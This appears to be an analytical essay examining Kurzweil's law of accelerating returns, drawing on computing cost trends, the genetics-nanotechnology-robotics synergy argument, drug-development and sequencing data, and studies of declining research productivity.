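The curve is a plain exponential when λ is zero and grows more slowly than that when λ is positive. When λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. The estimate of λ was negative for all six series, by more than chance could explain, which is strong evidence that information technology accelerated over the century.

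It is much weaker evidence for Kurzweil's explanation. The researchers also tried his double exponential and a "piecewise" curve made of two plain exponentials with a single change of speed between them. With a penalty for extra adjustable parameters, the piecewise curve scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

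A double exponential implies that each improvement keeps speeding up later ones, while two exponentials imply that something sped up computing once and progress was then steady again. The same choice arises for world output, between a smooth hyperbola and Hanson's growth modes. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break in computer speeds around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts. Kurzweil's three doubling times could come from one such break and a few noisy decades.

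Nagy and colleagues prefer not to rely on the piecewise curve, because a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out more. They warn that all their curves describe the past and may predict the future poorly. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so the series end at about the time clock speeds levelled off.

### How other technologies compare

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. It fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, did best. Under this rule, costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every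 year, was close behind.

The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Solar panel production, for example, doubles every three years while costs fall by 10% a year, or 27% per doubling. If production started doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 19% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Too few technologies had such changes in production growth for the researchers to tell which law predicts better. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

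Wright's law does not by itself imply accelerating returns. Costs fall faster only if production grows at an ever higher rate, and that growth can't continue once a product serves its whole market.

Farmer and Lafond had price data on 66 technologies. Thirteen showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. The others improved at very different speeds:

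| Technology | Average fall in price per year | Years for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 1.9 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 12 |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 35 |

More than half of the 53 improving technologies got cheaper by about 7% a year or less. Apart from computer hardware and DNA sequencing, none got cheaper by more than about 11% a year. The price of coal has no long-term trend over 150 years.

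Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five latest yearly price changes. They treated prices as a random walk around a steady trend, so a bad year permanently raises the starting point for later years. In the simplest version, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from accumulated random shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. With five years of data, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. Actual errors grew about as fast as predicted.

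At horizons of more than 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast from past rates, though few records were long enough to test this. If returns were accelerating, progress should have been faster than forecast. Forecasts based on more years of data were also more accurate, as they should be if each technology's rate of progress stays roughly constant.

To cover technologies with no price records, Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 fields. Among about 30 fields with measured improvement rates, those whose patents were more central in the patent citation network had improved faster. They used this link to predict a rate for every field. The predicted rates ranged from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 229% for software that manages computer networks, and most of the fastest fields were software. The method gives each field one constant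 rate, so it can't detect acceleration.

Over a few decades, computing costs fall roughly exponentially, as those of many other products do. But they fall exceptionally fast, so their rate of decline should not be used to forecast technology in general. Progress was uneven even within computing. Gray noted in 1999 that computer hardware was doubling every 18 months, while the scientific literature on computing took five years to double. For most other technologies, nobody has a century of data that could show whether their progress has sped up.

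### Has computing sped up since 2000?

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The estimate covers 24 types of chip and gives more weight to those that sold more. Performance is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so using shorter, less precise numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

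Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave the same figure in November 2026. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the period measured.

Kurzweil's formula predicted growth of nearly 120% a year by this time. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 years, which is still longer than the one year Kurzweil reported in 2001. By this measure, progress in computing has slowed since 2000, to a pace between those he found for the 1950s and the 1990s.

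The comparison is not exact, because Kurzweil's later machines were general-purpose computers, while these chips do one kind of arithmetic very quickly. Epoch AI also uses the price buyers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge. If chip designers' margins rose during the AI boom, the cost of making a given amount of computing power fell faster than its price.

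The 37-fold gain in cost-effectiveness since 2016 averages to a doubling about every 1.7 years, but most of it came early. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, was nearly ten times as cost-effective as the P100. The GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, is only about four times as cost-effective as the A100. Part of the earlier jump came from a one-time change, the addition of circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, which is the main operation in AI.

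Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, more because of higher spending than better value for money. Despite this spending, the one-year doubling time of the 1990s has not returned.

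## Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as mutually reinforcing

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil attributes the singularity to the "interplay and myriad synergies" of several technological revolutions, not to faster computers alone. He later concentrated on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). If each field speeds up the others, all three might accelerate even if none could do so on its own.

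### Where the grouping came from

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the kind of nanotechnology that Kurzweil has in mind. In 1981, he suggested that a machine could hold reactive molecules in precise positions so that they bond only where the designer wants. He named such machines "assemblers" in 1986 and published a detailed technical analysis in 1992, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) traces the assembler to two older ideas. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that physics allows building things atom by atom, and von Neumann had described a machine that copies itself from a supply of parts. A tabletop assembler containing trillions of molecular robot arms could make clothes, computers or more assemblers for pennies per pound.

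Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, grouped the three fields for a different reason. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that engineered organisms, molecule-sized robots and intelligent machines could all copy themselves. He also warned that a small group might misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when a colleague told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He then thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was likely within 20 years.

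In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil stressed that the three fields Joy had described as dangers also share a basis in information. His chapter on GNR describes genetics as the intersection of information and biology, and nanotechnology as the intersection of information and the physical world. By robotics he mainly means artificial intelligence. This shared basis allows the three fields to exchange information.

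Kurzweil usually defended Joy's view that such technology was possible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years. That implied they would arrive in about 2026, but nobody has built one.

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, with inspections like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale. Kurzweil answered that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. If the supposed links between the fields are strong, giving up nanotechnology would also slow medicine and computing. The two did agree on some points, and *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil,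 2006) mentions a newspaper article in which they jointly criticized the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome.

### What each field should give the others

Kurzweil's writings contain five main links.

| From | To | Expected help |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Nanotechnology | Working molecular machines to learn from, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells |
| Nanotechnology | Genetics | An artificial cell nucleus that prevents copying errors in DNA |
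| Nanotechnology | AI | Three-dimensional molecular computers, and tiny robots that scan the brain from inside so that engineers can copy its methods |
| Computing and AI | Genetics | The power to read genomes and design treatments |
| AI | Nanotechnology | Solutions to the remaining design problems of assemblers |

Kurzweil calls the relation between AI and nanotechnology a chicken-and-egg question. Strong AI, meaning AI at or above human level, could finish designing assemblers, or assemblers could supply the computers and brain scans that strong AI needs. He expected the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, the most important advances in nanotechnology around 2025, and strong AI in 2029.

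Genetics has no direct link to AI in the table. It can contribute to a loop only through nanotechnology, unless biological research helps AI in some way that Kurzweil did not emphasize.

### When mutual help becomes acceleration

Two fields can help each other a great deal without accelerating. To see why, let A₁ and A₂ be the levels of two technologies, and hold outside research effort constant. Each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, at a rate set by its own β, and benefits from the other at a rate set by its γ (gamma):

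growth rate of A₁ = c₁ × A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^(γ₁)

growth rate of A₂ = c₂ × A₂^(−β₂) × A₁^(γ₂)

This is the idea production function, except that improving the other technology has the same effect as adding researchers. If γ₁ is 0.5, for example, making the second technology four times better doubles the growth rate of the first.

Call the two growth rates g₁ and g₂. The first technology speeds up only while the help it receives outweighs its own rising difficulty, and the same is true of the second:

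γ₁g₂ > β₁g₁

γ₂g₁ > β₂g₂

Multiplying the two conditions together cancels the growth rates and leaves

γ₁γ₂ > β₁β₂

If this condition fails, one technology may speed up for a while as it benefits from the more advanced one, but both eventually slow down. If it holds, both eventually accelerate, and in this model they reach infinity at a finite date.

In the simplest case, the two technologies are identical, β is 1 for both, and the first doubling takes 12 months. All times in the table are in months.

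| Help from the other technology (γ) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 384 | 372 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6 | 46 |

When both γs are 0.8, their product is 0.64, which is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When both are 1.2, the product is 1.44 and each doubling takes less time. The doubling times match those of a single technology with returns of 0.8 or 1.2, because two identical technologies that speed each other up behave like one that speeds itself up.

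In the row for 0.8, help from the other field cuts the time for a 32-fold improvement from 31 years to less than seven, but progress still slows down. The phrase "mutually reinforcing" can therefore be misleading, because two fields can benefit from each other without their progress accelerating.

Because the condition multiplies the two links, a strong link can't make up for a missing one. Suppose both βs are 1, AI helps biology with a γ of 3, and biology helps AI with a γ of 0.2. The product of the γs is only 0.6. If outside investment still keeps AI growing steadily, biology's growth rate settles at γ/β times AI's. If γ/β is 0.5 and AI doubles every year, biology doubles every two years, which is fast but steady.

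A third technology can lower the threshold. If three identical technologies each receive help from the other two, γ only has to exceed half of β. Kurzweil is therefore right that more links make acceleration easier, provided the links exist. AI that improves AI would also lower the threshold, because it would offset part of AI's own β.

### Biology as an information technology

Kurzweil's case for genetics starts from the fact that genes are a code. Drug researchers used to look for substances that happened to work without too many side effects. Once they understand the chemical steps behind a disease, they can design a drug to interrupt one of them, or switch off the gene responsible. Kurzweil concludes that as biology comes to involve reading and rewriting information, it will advance at the same exponential pace as information technology.

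Kurzweil warns against assuming that progress continues at a constant speed, and his best example is the Human Genome Project. Critics calculated that reading the human genome would take thousands of years at the early pace, but the project met its 15-year schedule.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time for the cost to halve |
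|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to October 2015 | $7,700 | $1,250 | 17 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 | $525 | 5 years |

The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen about 180,000-fold, far more than the cost of computing fell in the same time. Most of the drop came in a single burst, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Cheaper computing helped to piece the fragments together, but computing was improving too slowly to explain sequencing costs that halved every five months. After the burst, the halving time lengthened to five years. This pattern looks like one S-curve followed by another rather than continuous acceleration. Companies have since advertised genomes for $100 or less, so another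 burst may be under way, although those prices leave out some of the costs the institute counts.

### Faster design, slow trials

Of the links in the table, AI's contribution to biology has been the largest. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for a single protein. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists now also use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature.

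In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Each genome was about 5,400 letters long, compared with several million for a typical bacterium and three billion for a human.

AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. This data made AI better at biology, but not at building AI. In the model's terms, biology's help to AI is therefore close to zero, even though AI's help to biology is large.

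Better design tools also shorten only part of the path to a new medicine. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate for a disease that scars the lungs. It had the candidate, now called rentosertib, by early 2021. The company announced the start of Phase 3, the large final trial before approval, in September 2026 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

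Rentosertib will then have taken ten or eleven years from start to finish. If AI had done the design stage ten times faster still, patients would get the drug about 16 months earlier. Most of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them. Trials for this disease usually measure how much lung capacity patients lose over a year, and faster computers can't shorten that wait.

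Drug research shows that faster tools can do little to raise final output. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, counted the new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending. The number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of about 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

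They blamed the decline on several causes that better laboratory tools do not address. A new drug has to beat older ones that already work well and often cost little, and regulators ask for more evidence after each safety failure. The decline has since stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Michael Ringel and colleagues (2020) found a modest recovery after 2010, which they attributed partly to better genetic evidence about which targets cause disease.

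That recovery suggests that the most promising way for AI to help is by raising the share of drugs that succeed in human trials. About nine in ten now fail, and companies must pay for those failures too. If AI doubled the success rate, each research dollar would yield nearly twice as many drugs, even if trials took as long as before. Early results are mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, which is about the usual rate. The sample was small, especially for Phase 2.

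Doubling the success rate would also be a one-time gain, since it can't rise above 100%. For drug development to keep accelerating, researchers would need simulations that predict a drug's effects in a whole patient so reliably that regulators accept them in place of trials.

### The missing assembler

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their exchange of letters. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

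Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to their neighbors. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The known ones work in water, so they can't make anything unstable in water, and living things have never made steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and keeping the wrong molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work this way.

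Kurzweil sided with Drexler and argued that life itself proves assemblers possible, because nobody would be alive if Smalley's objection were valid. This is a good reply to Smalley's argument about fingers but not to his argument about water. Cells show that molecular machines can build with proteins in water, which Smalley accepted, but they are not evidence that a dry machine could build almost anything.

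The dispute went on for years with few experiments to settle it. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision. The council found their reliability very difficult to predict and recommended experiments, as the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* explains.

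Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes experiments with a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument precise enough to act on single atoms. Researchers have used it to remove chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, place small carbon fragments at chosen sites, and join carbon to carbon by repeating mechanical steps. They have begun to build short carbon chains this way, two atoms at a time. Drexler was therefore right that positioning alone can control some reactions without water or enzymes. But the list of reactions is still short, and *Mechanosynthesis* states that the experiments do not amount to an assembler.

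A useful assembler would also have to copy itself, and nobody is close to building one that can. Kurzweil concedes Smalley's point that a single molecular robot would need millions of years to make a noticeable amount of anything. Trillions would have to work at once, and he thinks they could be affordable only if they built one another.

Kurzweil expected full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s partly because the smallest parts of machines had been shrinking by a steady factor each decade. Chipmakers reached the nanometer scale by etching ever finer patterns into silicon, but even the finest etching does not produce a machine that picks up and joins molecules. The trend was also not clearly accelerating. In 2001, Kurzweil put the shrinkage at 5.6-fold per decade in each dimension and called it double exponential, but by 2003 his figure was about fourfold.

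In the route to nanotechnology that Drexler described in 2003, engineers would first design proteins and other molecules that assemble themselves in water, then use these to build machines with a little control over position, and then use those machines to build better ones. AI-designed proteins have made the first step much easier, so genetics and AI are both contributing to nanotechnology, but the later steps have not been done.

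### Computers and brain maps without nanobots

Joy expected molecular electronics to mature within a decade and keep Moore's law going for another 30 years. He thought that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means doubling every 18 months. The price-performance of Nvidia's AI chips has improved almost that fast since 2016, but the chips are silicon, and molecular circuits contributed nothing. So although Joy was roughly right about the speed, his forecast doesn't support the idea that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology speeds up computing.

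Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology to advance AI through brain scanning. He predicted that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection from close up. Engineers would then copy the brain's methods into AI. In a cruder approach he described, researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin layers and photograph each one.

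In 2024, researchers used images of thin layers to publish a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. AI software traced the cells from one image to the next, and people corrected its mistakes. Brain mapping has so far helped AI far less. Developers built systems that write, program and prove theorems by training them mainly on text, without any detailed map of a brain.

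The two links back to AI, from nanotechnology and from biology, are thus weak or absent, though that could change. The coupled equations assume that a technology helps its partner a little more with each improvement, but an assembler is useless until it works. If AI solved the design problems, nanotechnology could suddenly start to help AI after decades of contributing nothing. Kurzweil's loop therefore remains possible, but there is no evidence so far that it has started.

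### Robots with bodies

By "robotics" Kurzweil mainly means AI, but genetics and nanotechnology also need machines that can handle physical things. Such machines have spread at an ordinary industrial pace. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, an increase of about 9% a year. Humanoid robots are newer, and their numbers are growing faster from a low base. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025.

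In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an AI model had directed a robotic laboratory through six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside living cells. The model chose the mixtures, the robots tested them, and the cost of production fell by 40%. This is the closest thing so far to the loop that Kurzweil describes, and it works because the reactions, unlike drug trials, are small, cheap and finished within hours.

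### Quiggin's objection

The Australian economist John Quiggin objected early on that the supposed links between these fields hide the lack of progress within each one. He first published his review of Kurzweil's book as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) and reissued it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) as a guide to the current debate about AI. He noted that he could download shelves of text in minutes, but his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. When critics point to slow progress in transport, he wrote, believers reply that nanotechnology will assemble goods on the spot, and they count on AI to solve any remaining problems.

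Quiggin saw nothing in recent biotechnology to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He considered nanotechnology mostly hype, helped by people applying the word to ordinary chips with very small parts. His view of nanotechnology has held up well, but his view of biotechnology has not, since the messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 are comparable to penicillin in speed and reach. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and approval took most of a year, even in an emergency.

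Quiggin thought only Moore's law was worth taking seriously, and that its importance depended on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing halves and people buy two and a half times as much, they spend 25% more on it, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and computing becomes a nearly free service in an economy that otherwise carries on as before. The dividing line between these outcomes is an elasticity of 1, and in 2005 Quiggin estimated that the actual figure was slightly higher.

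His number is also a test of whether biology and manufacturing are becoming information technologies. If they are, people will keep finding new uses for cheaper computing in both fields, and the elasticity will stay above 1. Quiggin's example was communications, which he said improved by 4% or 5% a year for decades and by 70% a year once the signals became digital. His comparison of a 2,400-baud modem with megabit broadband 15 years later implies growth closer to 50% a year, which is still much faster than before. He also used weather forecasting to show why other fields might not follow. Each equal gain in forecast accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady improvement.

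*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies the argument to the AI boom. In one scenario, highly intelligent AI systems grow until they take over the economy. In the other, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others largely unaffected, and most of the money invested in data centers is lost. Quiggin finds the second a little more plausible but thinks nobody can be sure. Even his pessimistic scenario now includes a transformation of mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the subtitle of his October post, where he placed superhuman AI 20 years away.

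## Research effort and what it yields

Each research dollar has bought less progress over time in other fields as well as in drug research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the yield of research in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort had risen steeply while progress stayed steady or slowed. Their figures are the most widely used evidence on the returns to research, r, and therefore on whether progress can speed itself up.

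### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

The study splits growth into two factors:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% in one year, and decades later it takes 400 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. The measure therefore includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as staff, and gives more weight to better-paid researchers.

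The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, as Moore's law predicts, but the effective number of researchers needed rose 18-fold. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. Yields of four major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research devoted to them rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in medicine as the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease, divided by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. Between 1975 and 2006, this productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25, depending on the disease and the measure. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded US firms in the paper's sample, with an average decline of about 10% a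 year.

Bloom and colleagues measured technology across the whole economy by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Research effort rose more than 20-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth roughly halved, so research productivity fell 41-fold. They calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth from slowing.

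### From research productivity to returns

A fall in research productivity means that β, the exponent for how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, is above zero. β equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. For the US economy, that is about 5% divided by 1.6%, which gives the study's figure of 3.1. If λ is 1, so that doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, r is 1/β.

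| Area | Growth of technology per year | Rise in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35% | 18-fold | 0.2 | About 5 |
| Yields of four US crops, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6- to 24-fold | 3 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| TFP of the US economy, 1930s–2000s | 1.6% | More than 20-fold | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Bloom and colleagues also give a β of 2.4 for the US economy, with λ set to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. This leaves r almost unchanged, at 0.75/2.4, or 0.31. Combining the lower β with a λ of 1 would still give an r of only 0.42.

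With r at 0.32, maintaining the same percentage growth rate takes 8.6 times as much research effort after each doubling of TFP. Steady growth has therefore depended on a steadily growing supply of researchers. If research effort stopped growing now, a TFP growth rate of 1.25% a year would halve in about 26 years. If all research effort came from technology itself, each doubling of TFP would take more than four times as long as the one before.

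Returns this low are still compatible with the long acceleration before 1900, because the threshold for acceleration in Kremer's population model is one third, almost exactly the modern estimate of returns.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r for chips is about 16 times higher. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times over the period, while TFP doubled less than twice, so each doubling in transistors needed only a small increase in effort. We can therefore infer little about r from an 18-fold or 41-fold fall in research productivity without accounting for the progress made. An r of 5 would be far above the threshold for runaway growth if a chip with twice as many transistors could do twice as much chip research. In practice, engineers have needed millions of times more transistors to automate even part of their work.

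### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on the unit used to measure progress. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues also use units inconsistently, measuring crop yields in percentages and medical progress in years of life.

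Bloom and colleagues concede that their unit, percentage growth, is a convenient definition and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. This is a good objection to the claim that human creativity is running out, but it matters much less for accelerating-returns models, which are also about percentage growth.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the count of researchers. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, and when Bloom and colleagues leave out unrelated research, their estimate of the rise in research effort falls from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half the remaining work went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, and that the most gifted engineers moved to software. Together these assumptions would cancel the rise. Guzey and colleagues use them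 to show how fragile the figure is, and do not believe the rise was zero. The wage adjustment already covers part of the loss of talent, because firms pay weaker researchers less. A smaller rise in effort would also push r for chips further above 1, to about 7 for the eightfold figure.

Their strongest criticism is that total factor productivity (TFP) is a poor measure of technological progress. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP reflects recessions, bad management and badly allocated capital as well as technology, and it misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. The 41-fold fall is therefore much less secure than the 18-fold one.

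### Ideas or markets?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine: from research to ideas, and from ideas to growth. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had not declined. Firms that patented more still had larger productivity gains, by about the same margin as before. But the part of firms' growth that patents did not explain fell.

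Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the average firm's patents per research dollar have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data vary so much that the true change could be zero. Breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a test that identifies the telephone and frozen food as breakthroughs. The article attributes the slowdown to markets, where less productive firms have been gaining share from more productive ones.

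Patents are also an awkward measure because US courts and lawmakers have made them easier to get and defend since the 1980s, so firms may be patenting more of what they find. Firms could also get more patents per research dollar even if each doubling requires more spending. The market explanation can't account for chips, since transistor counts measure what engineers achieved whether or not the best firms won customers. Fort and colleagues do, however, give a reason to think that 0.32 is too low an estimate of the returns to ideas in the wider economy.

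### Growing resources as part of the law

Kurzweil could accept most of these findings. Part of his law is that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, so he expects research effort to grow. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* makes the historical case for this view. Ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and devote more resources to the search. Because growth has sped up over the long run, the improved ability and added resources must usually have outweighed the increasing difficulty.

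This defense works for the law as Kurzweil words it, but not for his equations. If the spending in those equations is research spending, an 18-fold increase should have made transistor counts grow 18 times as fast, but they kept growing at 35% a year.

Under this defense, the law also depends on where the next researchers come from. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that successive improvements can require more computation but less human effort, which speeds up progress wherever people are the scarce input.

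### Counting innovations and disruptive papers

Other researchers have looked for a slowdown in the output of science. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center, counted about 7,200 innovations listed in a history of science and technology. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked around 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600.

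Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and therefore useless as a measure of innovation. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the fifteen lists behind his own milestone chart. Huebner's list may also undercount recent work whose importance historians had not yet recognized. Dividing by population also hides the total number of innovations. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person would mean about twelve times as many innovations a year. Huebner's count is consistent with falling output per person, but it is not evidence that total innovation was falling.

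In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations instead of a historian's judgment to measure how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. Their index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. If ten later papers cite it and two of them also cite its sources, it scores 0.6, or less if other papers cite only the sources. Average scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 for papers, and by about 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010 for patents. The number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew.

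Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the decline to a flaw in the data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the top score, since nobody can cite its sources. Incomplete databases leave many older papers without recorded references, and a plotting error hid these papers in the original charts. Without them, most of the decline disappears. Park and colleagues answered that a significant decline remains even under their critics' rules. Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, which lowers scores whatever the quality of the science. The size of the decline is therefore very uncertain. The finding that holds up best is that the number of highly disruptive works has stayed flat, which again suggests a constant output from a growing effort.

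### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research yields diminishing returns because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought it would be especially strong in the study of the brain, and that human-level AI would have to wait for a scientific understanding of human thought.

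In *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), Kurzweil answered that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks. He reasoned that its design comes from the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of that concerns the brain. The rest of the brain's apparent complexity, in his view, comes from repetition and learning.

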